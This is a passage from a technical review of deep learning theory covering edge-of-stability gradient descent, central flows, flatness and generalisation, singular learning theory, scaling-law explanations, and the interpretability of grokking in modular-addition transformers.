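Suppose the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. If the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the weight crosses the minimum every time but lands closer to it. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the weight lands further away. After 50 steps, an initial error of 1 has shrunk to 0.005 in the first case and grown to 117 in the second. The weight converges only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

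With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic bowl, gradient descent acts independently along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and its direction is the first to become unstable. A small enough patch of any smooth surface is close to quadratic, even though a network's loss surface as a whole isn't a bowl, so the traditional advice was to choose a learning rate $\eta$ that keeps $2/\eta$ above the sharpness.

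### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that this advice doesn't hold for neural networks. They used all the training data at every step to avoid the randomness of batches. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and after about 215 more steps the loss rose sharply.

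But training did not diverge. The loss began falling again, though unevenly, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and his co-authors called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Standard momentum, which carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step, raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, and in runs that used it the sharpness rose to that value.

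A small enough learning rate would avoid the edge, but training would be very slow. In a VGG image network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

Nobody knows why the sharpness keeps rising. The effect is weaker in wider networks, which fits the theory of the lazy regime, where the curvature hardly changes during training.

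### How oscillations reduce sharpness

The two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ can show how training continues when the sharpness is above the limit. If the task is to learn $s = 1$, every pair of weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ fits exactly, and the sharpness there is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The sharpness is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 25 when they are 5 and 0.2, which is too high for a learning rate of 0.1.

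Suppose training starts near the sharp solution, with weights 5 and 0.21. The error $r = 1 - w_1w_2$ is −0.05. It changes sign at every step and at first grows by about half each time, reaching a size of 4 after 12 steps. With infinitely small steps, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ would stay constant, but a step of finite size multiplies it by $1 - \eta^2r^2$. This factor is almost 1 while the error is small, but when the error reaches 4, a step removes 16% of the difference. The weights become more equal, the sharpness drops below 20 and the error shrinks to zero. Training ends at an exact fit with a sharpness of about 13.

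Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this happens for a wide class of loss functions. Quadratic approximations miss it because it comes from the next, cubic term. Let $x$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then, approximately,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\Bigl(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\Bigr).$$

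Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises steadily, and once it is above the limit, the oscillation grows. When $x^2$ passes $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it is below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. A change of variables turns these equations into the ones ecologists use to model predators and prey.

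Damian and his co-authors proved that, under mild conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path along which the loss falls and the sharpness never exceeds $2/\eta$. Their analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time. More often, several directions are unstable at once, and their interactions can be chaotic.

### Central flows

The average path may be predictable even if the oscillations aren't. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for it, which they call the central flow. If $S$ is the sharpness and one direction is unstable, it is

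$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\Bigl[\nabla L + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S\Bigr], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

The first term in the bracket is ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps. The second pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, with a strength set by $\sigma^2$, the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of $\sigma^2$ holds the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$, and in the notation of Damian and co-workers it is $2\alpha/\beta$. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and similar conditions determine it. When the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, the second term vanishes.

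Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training in six small networks, including a ResNet, a transformer and Mamba, a newer sequence model. The tasks were a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting problem. In general, the weights stayed close to the central flow for the whole run but drifted far from the path of ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve. In a vision transformer with three unstable directions, it predicted the variance of the oscillations along each direction, even though they looked erratic.

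The equation separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the network along the surface faster but also confines it to flatter regions. The loss along the central flow never rises, so the jumps in a real loss curve come from oscillation across the valley.

The same paper derives central flows for RMSProp, which gives each weight its own step size, and for a simplified version with one adaptive step size for all weights. In both, the oscillations steer training into flatter regions, where the optimiser can take larger steps. Removing this steering from the equations made training slower.

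The approximation gets worse at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU. It is also often less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than for squared error. Its derivation is heuristic. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found that the central flow emerges as a limit of gradient descent in a steep valley with a gently sloping floor. The weights bounce across the valley from step to step, go through the self-stabilisation cycle more slowly, and drift along the floor more slowly still. Berthier's calculation doesn't bound the errors, so its results are strongly supported conjectures rather than theorems.

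In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) added flows for momentum and for Adam and AdamW, the optimisers used to train many large models. These flows also tracked training in experiments, but only when every step used all the data.

When training uses random batches, as it does in practice, the sharpness of the full loss stays below $2/\eta$. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, settles at $2/\eta$ instead. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the usual threshold disappears with the Muon optimiser, and that what keeps Muon stable is unclear.

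### Do flat solutions generalise better?

If training favours flat regions and flat solutions generalise well, this would help explain why networks generalise. The idea dates from the 1990s. Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe, which tightens compression and PAC-Bayes bounds. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises sharpness, often improves test accuracy, which also supports the idea.

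However, networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. The weights 1 and 1 give the same function as 10 and 0.1, but the sharpness is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits this point to Dinh and co-workers (2017) and reports that later studies found no notable correlation between sharpness and generalisation, even with measures that rescaling the weights doesn't change. *Product-Stability* (2026) cites Jiang and co-workers as evidence that the two are correlated, but *Conflicting Biases* cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that they hardly are.

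Flat solutions can also generalise badly. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that any set of labels, even meaningless ones, has arbitrarily flat solutions that fit it. Gradient descent didn't reach these solutions in the paper's experiments, and under assumptions that match the experiments, flatness does imply generalisation over part of the range of the data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that a tighter boundary between classes can raise the sharpness of a network that generalises perfectly.

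*Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) defends flatness but measures it by a soft count of the Hessian's significant eigenvalues instead of by the largest one. It shows that this count captures the expected generalisation gap for networks whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, under a further condition on the errors. This claim is narrower than the original and more plausible, because the largest eigenvalue describes only one direction out of millions.

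If training continues after a classifier gets all its training examples right, it tends towards neural collapse, the extreme clustering by class mentioned earlier. In the last hidden layer, each class shrinks towards a single point. Seen from the centre of these points, every pair is the same angle apart, about 96° for ten classes. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites work by Han and co-workers on grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Their title, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*, gives their conclusion about generalisation.

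### Counting the ways to stay at the bottom

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights give the same function. In the two-weight network, the exact fits form a curve, and the loss is flat along it.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how quickly the room around a minimum shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then in the simplest case

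$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of $w^2$, the weight can move by $\epsilon^{1/2}$ in either direction, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. For $w^4$ it can move by $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, these distances are 0.01 and 0.1. When the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, their contributions add up. A weight that has no effect contributes nothing, so $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of weights the network effectively uses.

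The coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't depend on curvature. A loss of $100w^2$ also has $\lambda = \tfrac12$, as does every exact fit of the two-weight network, whether its sharpness is 2 or 100. Lau and co-workers proved that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave the coefficient unchanged, so Dinh and co-workers' objection to sharpness doesn't apply to the coefficient.

The coefficient matters because of its role in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of choosing one. The free energy $F$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant. With $n$ training examples and a minimum of loss $L$ in the region,

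$$F \approx nL + \lambda\ln n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. At equal loss and 10,000 examples, the second term is 4.6 for the $w^2$ minimum and 2.3 for the flatter $w^4$ minimum. Other things being equal, this makes the flatter minimum ten times as probable.

More data can make a complicated solution more probable than a simple one. Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and $\lambda = 10$, and the complicated one has a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda = 20$. The simple solution is more probable up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the complicated solution's lower loss outweighs its higher $\lambda$, and the probability shifts quickly to it, so this kind of learning proceeds in stages.

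### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values of $\lambda$ are known for very few kinds of network. To estimate it elsewhere, Lau and co-workers start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small gradient steps with random noise added, plus a weak pull back towards $w^*$. They record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}.$$

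If we ignore the pull, the average rise in the simple cases is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the method gives the correct estimates, ½ and ¼.

The estimates were also accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true values are known. The true values are not known for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, so Lau and colleagues only compared estimates between training runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy. This fits the idea that training favours simple solutions, though each of these settings might improve accuracy in some other way.

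### Stages in the training of transformers

Developmental interpretability applies these tools to the question of how a network's internal structures form. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with 3 million weights. They divided training wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched the divisions:

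| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some components began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Others began to find earlier occurrences of the current token, which helps predict what comes next |
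| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

They did the same with a transformer of 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to predict zero, the best answer for a model that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. After that it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, many weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero, and the estimated coefficient fell markedly. Standard measures based on the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages.

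Other training runs gave similar divisions. But the evidence is only that the changes coincided with the boundaries, and the researchers looked for those changes after drawing the boundaries. With enough measures to choose from, some would match by chance. This is less of a concern for the components that attend to earlier tokens, because other researchers had already described them and devised ways to detect them.

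Later work examined models in more detail. In 2025, Wang and co-workers estimated separate coefficients for parts of a network and for different kinds of data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures susceptibilities, which describe how a model's components respond to small shifts in the data. Measurements for 780,000 tokens in context, in a Pythia model with 14 million weights, formed clusters that people could interpret, such as sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such structure, based on the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss encodes the steps of a computation as well as its results. Simon and colleagues think this community is seeking the same mechanics of learning as they are, with different tools.

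### Does a Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent?

The free-energy formula describes how probability shifts between regions of weights as the number of examples grows. Gradient descent updates a single setting of the weights over time, and nobody has proved that it will visit regions in the same order. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. They support it by citing experiments by Chen and co-workers on small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their inputs), in which both Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent jumped between solutions, with sudden changes in the estimated coefficient.

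The falls in the coefficient are harder to explain. The standard Bayesian transition goes from a simple solution to a complicated one, as in the example above, and deep linear networks also grow more complex as they learn. A fall at constant loss would lower the free energy, so it is consistent with the formula, but nobody has a theory of when it should happen.

The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. The estimate diverges if the noisy steps are too large, and doesn't settle in the time available if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the sampler can move to a better minimum. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports that some runs diverged during a search over settings. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum, but Hoogland and co-workers estimated it throughout training. They found that a strong enough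 pull kept the estimates stable and that batch size made little difference. These findings, together with the accurate results for deep linear networks, make comparisons under fixed settings fairly credible, but not the absolute values.

A sampler also can't measure the coefficient exactly as defined, because the definition takes the limit of ever smaller $\epsilon$. For example, a loss of $w^4 + 0.000001\,w^2$ has $\lambda = \tfrac12$, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only where the loss is below about $10^{-12}$, so any practical estimate would be near ¼. For a real network, the estimate may well be more useful than the true coefficient, since training never reaches such tiny differences in loss either. The estimate then describes the surface at a particular scale, and the theorems about $\lambda$ don't automatically apply to it.

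## Can theory predict how performance improves with scale?

Engineers planning a new model want to know how much a larger network or more text would help. They estimate this with scaling laws, power laws that relate test loss to the number of weights, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation. The laws come from fitting curves to the results of many training runs. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms that would produce such curves, and some give exponents that can be compared with measurements.

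### The laws and their revisions

Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI (2020) described the loss of language models with $N$ weights and $P$ training tokens by

$$L = \Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{N_c}{N}\Bigr)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_P} + \frac{P_c}{P}\Bigr]^{\alpha_P}.$$

With unlimited text, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha_N}$, and with an unlimited model as $P^{-\alpha_P}$. Both exponents were below 0.1, as Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, recount. In this formula the loss can fall all the way to zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Hoffmann and co-workers (2022), who trained a model called Chinchilla, therefore added a floor $E$:

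$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{P^{\alpha_P}}.$$

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this formula to the Chinchilla results and found $E = 1.82$, $A = 478$, $B = 2{,}144$, $\alpha_N = 0.35$ and $\alpha_P = 0.37$. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53 nats. With ten times as many of both, which takes a hundred times the computation, the predicted loss falls to 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13 nats.

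Leaving out the floor makes the exponents look much smaller. According to the same fit, going from 1 to 10 billion weights with unlimited text would lower the loss from 2.17 to 1.98. A power law without a floor describes that drop with an exponent of only 0.04, while the part of the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of 0.35.

The two teams also disagreed about how to divide additional computation between model size and training text. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and co-workers would have used about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and co-workers would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to both answers using transformers with only two layers, depending on whether they counted the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Other researchers have also attributed the disagreement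 to differences in learning-rate schedules.

Even the revised law is approximate. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the typical error fell from about 0.022 to 0.009. The exponent $\alpha_P$ ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 across these fits, compared with the 0.28 that Hoffmann and co-workers originally reported. The exponents also changed with the range of results included in the fit.

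None of this explains why the loss follows a power law. In a report by the news agency Europa Press, Atanasov compared the situation to astronomy after Kepler, who found regularities in the planets' orbits before Newton explained them with gravity.

### The simplest derivation

Suppose a task splits into independent pieces, or modes, such as the eigenfunctions of a kernel. Mode $k$ adds $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the error until the model learns it. A model that has learned the first $N$ modes is left with an error of

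$$\sum_{k>N} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the remaining error is 0.2 after 100 modes and 0.1 after 400, so halving it takes four times as many modes.

This derivation yields a power law only because it starts with mode weights that follow one. A full explanation also has to cover what the modes are, why their weights follow a power law and why a model learns them in order.

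Atanasov and colleagues can answer the last question for linear models. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics*, they studied ridge regression in very many dimensions. When examples are limited, any estimate of how the inputs vary together is noisy. On average, this noise has the same effect as a larger ridge penalty. Physicists call this kind of step renormalisation because it absorbs many random details into a change in one number.

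The enlarged ridge is the same $\kappa$ that set the learnabilities in kernel regression. If the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-2}$ and there is no added ridge, 100 examples give $\kappa \approx 0.00025$. The regression then learns most of each of roughly the first 64 modes and little of the modes far beyond them. Doubling the number of examples doubles the number of modes that are mostly learned, which justifies the sharp cutoff in the simple derivation.

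Atanasov and colleagues represent model size by passing the inputs through $N$ random features, and they train on $P$ examples. Whichever is scarcer, features or examples, limits performance, and the error falls as a power of that number, with an exponent that depends on the data. Increasing the more plentiful one usually brings the error towards a limit at a rate of $1/N$ for features or $1/P$ for examples, whatever the data. But they also found cases in which the randomness of the features limits performance even when there are more features than examples.

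Pehlevan suggests that the same mechanism may explain why overparameterised networks avoid overfitting. That remains a conjecture, since the model is linear in its weights.

### What might the modes be?

Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and co-workers, proposed a geometric explanation. If the inputs lie on a $d$-dimensional surface (a manifold), a model with $N$ weights can divide it into roughly $N$ patches, each about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. Within a patch, a linear approximation to a smooth function has an error of about the width squared, so the squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.35 would imply about 11 dimensions, and an exponent below 0.1 would imply more than 40. One can test this by estimating the dimension separately, but for language, Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface to measure.

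If $d$ is large, this formula predicts impractically slow learning, so data that networks learn well probably have more structure. Favero studied artificial grammars in which large elements consist of smaller ones, as sentences consist of phrases. The number of examples needed to learn them grows as a power of the input's dimension, not exponentially.

Michaud and co-workers (2023) proposed that models learn discrete skills, the most frequently used first. If the frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, the simple derivation applies with skills as the modes. It also gives an exponent for data. Among $P$ examples, skill $k$ comes up about $P\,k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ times. If learning any skill takes a fixed number of examples, the network learns about $P^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ skills, and the error falls as

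$$P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

An exponent of 0.35 for model size then implies 0.26 for data, which is close to the original Chinchilla value of 0.28 but not to the refitted 0.37. Later work has proved that the mechanism operates in artificial settings, such as a network learning many separate parity problems. In real text, it is unclear what counts as one skill. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) avoids that difficulty by using word frequencies directly. Its model predicts each token from the previous one, and the calculated loss curves closely match experiments on two collections of text.

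### Exponents that don't depend on the data

Power laws in the data may not be necessary. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When a penalty on large weights made a network drop the rare features, its loss was proportional to their total frequency, as in the simple derivation.

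When they made the network represent every feature, the loss came from interference, because activating one feature also slightly activated others. In $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between well-spread directions is about $1/m$. Doubling the width $m$ therefore halves this part of the loss, unless some features occur much more often than others.

In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the part of the loss that depends on size fell with model width $m$ as $m^{-0.91}$. Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of 0.88 from the Chinchilla results. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so width may not explain all of the decrease.

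*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) adds two more terms. One is inversely proportional to the number of layers. The other is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because the gradients of the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities shrink as predictions become more confident. The number of weights, $N$, is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. Liu and Gore argue that current language models share exponents of 1/3 for size and data and 1/6 for computation, and that different data change only the coefficients. With an exponent of 1/6, halving the loss above the floor would take 64 times the computation. When they let the time exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37.

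### When feature learning changes the exponent

A theory that assumes a network's features stay fixed during training can predict the wrong scaling exponent. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), such a model described linearised networks correctly but mispredicted the compute exponents of networks that learned features.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let the strengths of the features change during training. With fixed features, the loss falls with training time as $t^{-b}$, where a smaller $b$ means a harder task. If $b$ is below 1, feature learning makes the kernel keep growing, so later modes are learned sooner and the exponent rises to

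$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b = 0.5$, the new exponent is 0.67, so halving the loss takes 2.8 times as long instead of 4. On easier tasks, feature learning lowers the loss without changing the exponent. The exponent for model size stays the same in both cases.

The formula worked well for networks fitting functions on a circle and for an enlarged set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues assume that any new features are combinations of the starting ones, which may not be true of real networks.

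### Calculating an exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to deriving an exponent from language itself. Their formula, $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$, follows from how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between tokens $n$ apart fades as $n^{-\beta}$, while an estimate of it from $P$ tokens has a random error of about $P^{-1/2}$. The correlation is therefore detectable only up to a distance of about

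$$n^* \approx P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

A model that makes good use of the last $n^*$ tokens has a loss above the floor of about $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which equals $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. For the two collections they studied, the values were:

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much |
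| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times as much |

The measured exponents agreed with these ranges over most of the curves. In a stricter test, Cagnetta and colleagues looked at the loss for each context length separately. The theory predicts that these curves should coincide when $P$ is divided by $n^{2\beta}$ and the loss is multiplied by $n^{\gamma}$, and they very nearly did.

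The formula doesn't include the architecture, but whether it applies depends on the architecture. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a transformer, and they expect it to fail for kernels and shallow networks. In their experiments $n^*$ reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can accept more than 100,000.

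### The part played by architecture and optimiser

Barkeshli and colleagues varied the data to see what a scaling law requires. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, let a walker move along randomly chosen links, and trained transformers to predict its next stop. Nothing in these data follows a power law, yet the loss did. They then moved step by step towards real language, using two-layer transformers trained with µP:

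| Training sequences | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Text from the web | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random-walk result is less surprising for data than for model size, because counting how often each step occurs already gives an excess loss that falls as $1/P$ on any such network of points. Still, the experiment shows that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for a power law in the data.

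The exponents also depend on how the models are trained. With the standard parameterisation instead of µP, the exponents for web text were 0.35 for size and 0.51 for data. These runs also used longer contexts and larger batches, so the parameterisation may not account for the whole difference.

Each loss in such a study is the best result from a search over learning rates with one particular optimiser. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a perfect optimiser for each model size might remove the power law in $N$. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good weights, even though good weights exist.

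### How far the predictions agree

Several theories match the measurements chosen to test them, but they can't all hold generally. Cagnetta and colleagues predict exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 for data, about half the 1/3 that Liu and Gore expect. Liu and Gore suggest that text statistics set the exponent early in training and the cube-root law takes over later. The gap may also arise partly because Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss instead of the part above a floor, which tends to give smaller exponents.

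The results of Barkeshli and colleagues are evidence against the claim that scaling exponents never depend on the data, although they come from small two-layer models, which may lie outside the range that Liu and Gore have in mind. Changing only the training text of a large model would test the claim more directly. Proofs can't settle the question yet. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the rigorous theory of scaling laws doesn't cover transformers or attention, and it is still an open problem how the exponents depend on the training algorithm.

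### Why a smooth loss doesn't predict particular abilities

Even with an exact law for the loss, engineers couldn't predict when a model will acquire a particular ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats, about a fiftieth of the typical error in the refitted Chinchilla formula. If models learn discrete skills, the law's exponent indicates how quickly the number of learned skills grows. To predict when a model will learn a particular skill, we would also need to know the order in which it learns them.

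Many tasks also require several correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time completes 11% of the calculations without a mistake, and at 95% per step it completes 60%. A steady improvement in single predictions can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Models with the same loss may also differ in what they can do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the degree of superposition could affect how well such models reason or respond to reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

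## Has reverse engineering found exact mathematics in small networks?

Scaling laws average over everything a model does, so they can't show how it does any one thing. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find that out by reverse engineering a trained network, translating its weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes the founder of OpenAI's interpretability team, who first used "mechanistic" for the goal of understanding how weights "map to algorithms".

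People easily find patterns in large tables of numbers, including patterns that play no part in what a network computes. A claim that a network uses a particular algorithm is more credible if the algorithm predicts the network's outputs and if interfering with it changes those outputs in the expected way. Ideally, a theory should also derive the algorithm from the task and the training procedure. Researchers can apply all of these tests to small networks that do arithmetic, because they understand the task completely and can try every possible input.

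### Grokking

The best-studied case is the clock-adding transformer from the first section. It has one layer, four attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) and 512 neurons. Its task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the rest.

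The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed jump is called grokking, and Power and co-workers first reported it in 2022.

### Addition with waves

Write $P$ for the size of the clock, here 113. For a few whole numbers $k$, the frequencies, the network turns each input $a$ into the cosine and sine of $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the inputs using

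$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

and the matching identity for the sine. The output weights apply the same kind of identity to every possible answer $c$. Apart from differences in the strength of the waves, the score of each answer is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P}\Bigr).$$

Take a clock with five numbers and add 3 and 4. The sum is 7, so the right answer is 2. For $c = 2$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 5, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at every frequency:

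| Answer $c$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

On a clock of 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a very small error could make the network choose the wrong one. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

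Nanda and colleagues first checked the formula against the network's outputs. The network gives 113 scores for each pair, about 1.4 million numbers in total, and five cosines with fitted strengths account for 95% of their variance. Replacing the scores with the cosines lowered the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the part of the scores that the formula leaves out had slightly worsened the predictions.

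The formula also fits the network's internal activations. The output weights respond almost entirely to ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The predicted functions of $a+b$ explain 93–98% of the variance along these directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency fits well, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

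Interventions also gave the expected results. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Erasing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could look for those frequencies earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using them. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to depend on them for the training pairs, although the test loss hardly moved. The test accuracy jumped only after that, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

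Varma and co-workers explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this explanation correctly predicted new effects, including ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising when training continues on far fewer examples.

The transformer did not grok without some form of regularisation, though Thilak and co-workers argue that other networks can grok without it. The measurements require the frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can't use them to predict when the jump will come.

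### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that finding sines and cosines in a network isn't enough to tell how the network uses them. They trained one-layer transformers to add on a clock of 59 numbers. With ordinary attention, their example network multiplied sines and cosines as described above, which they call the clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally, the network used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

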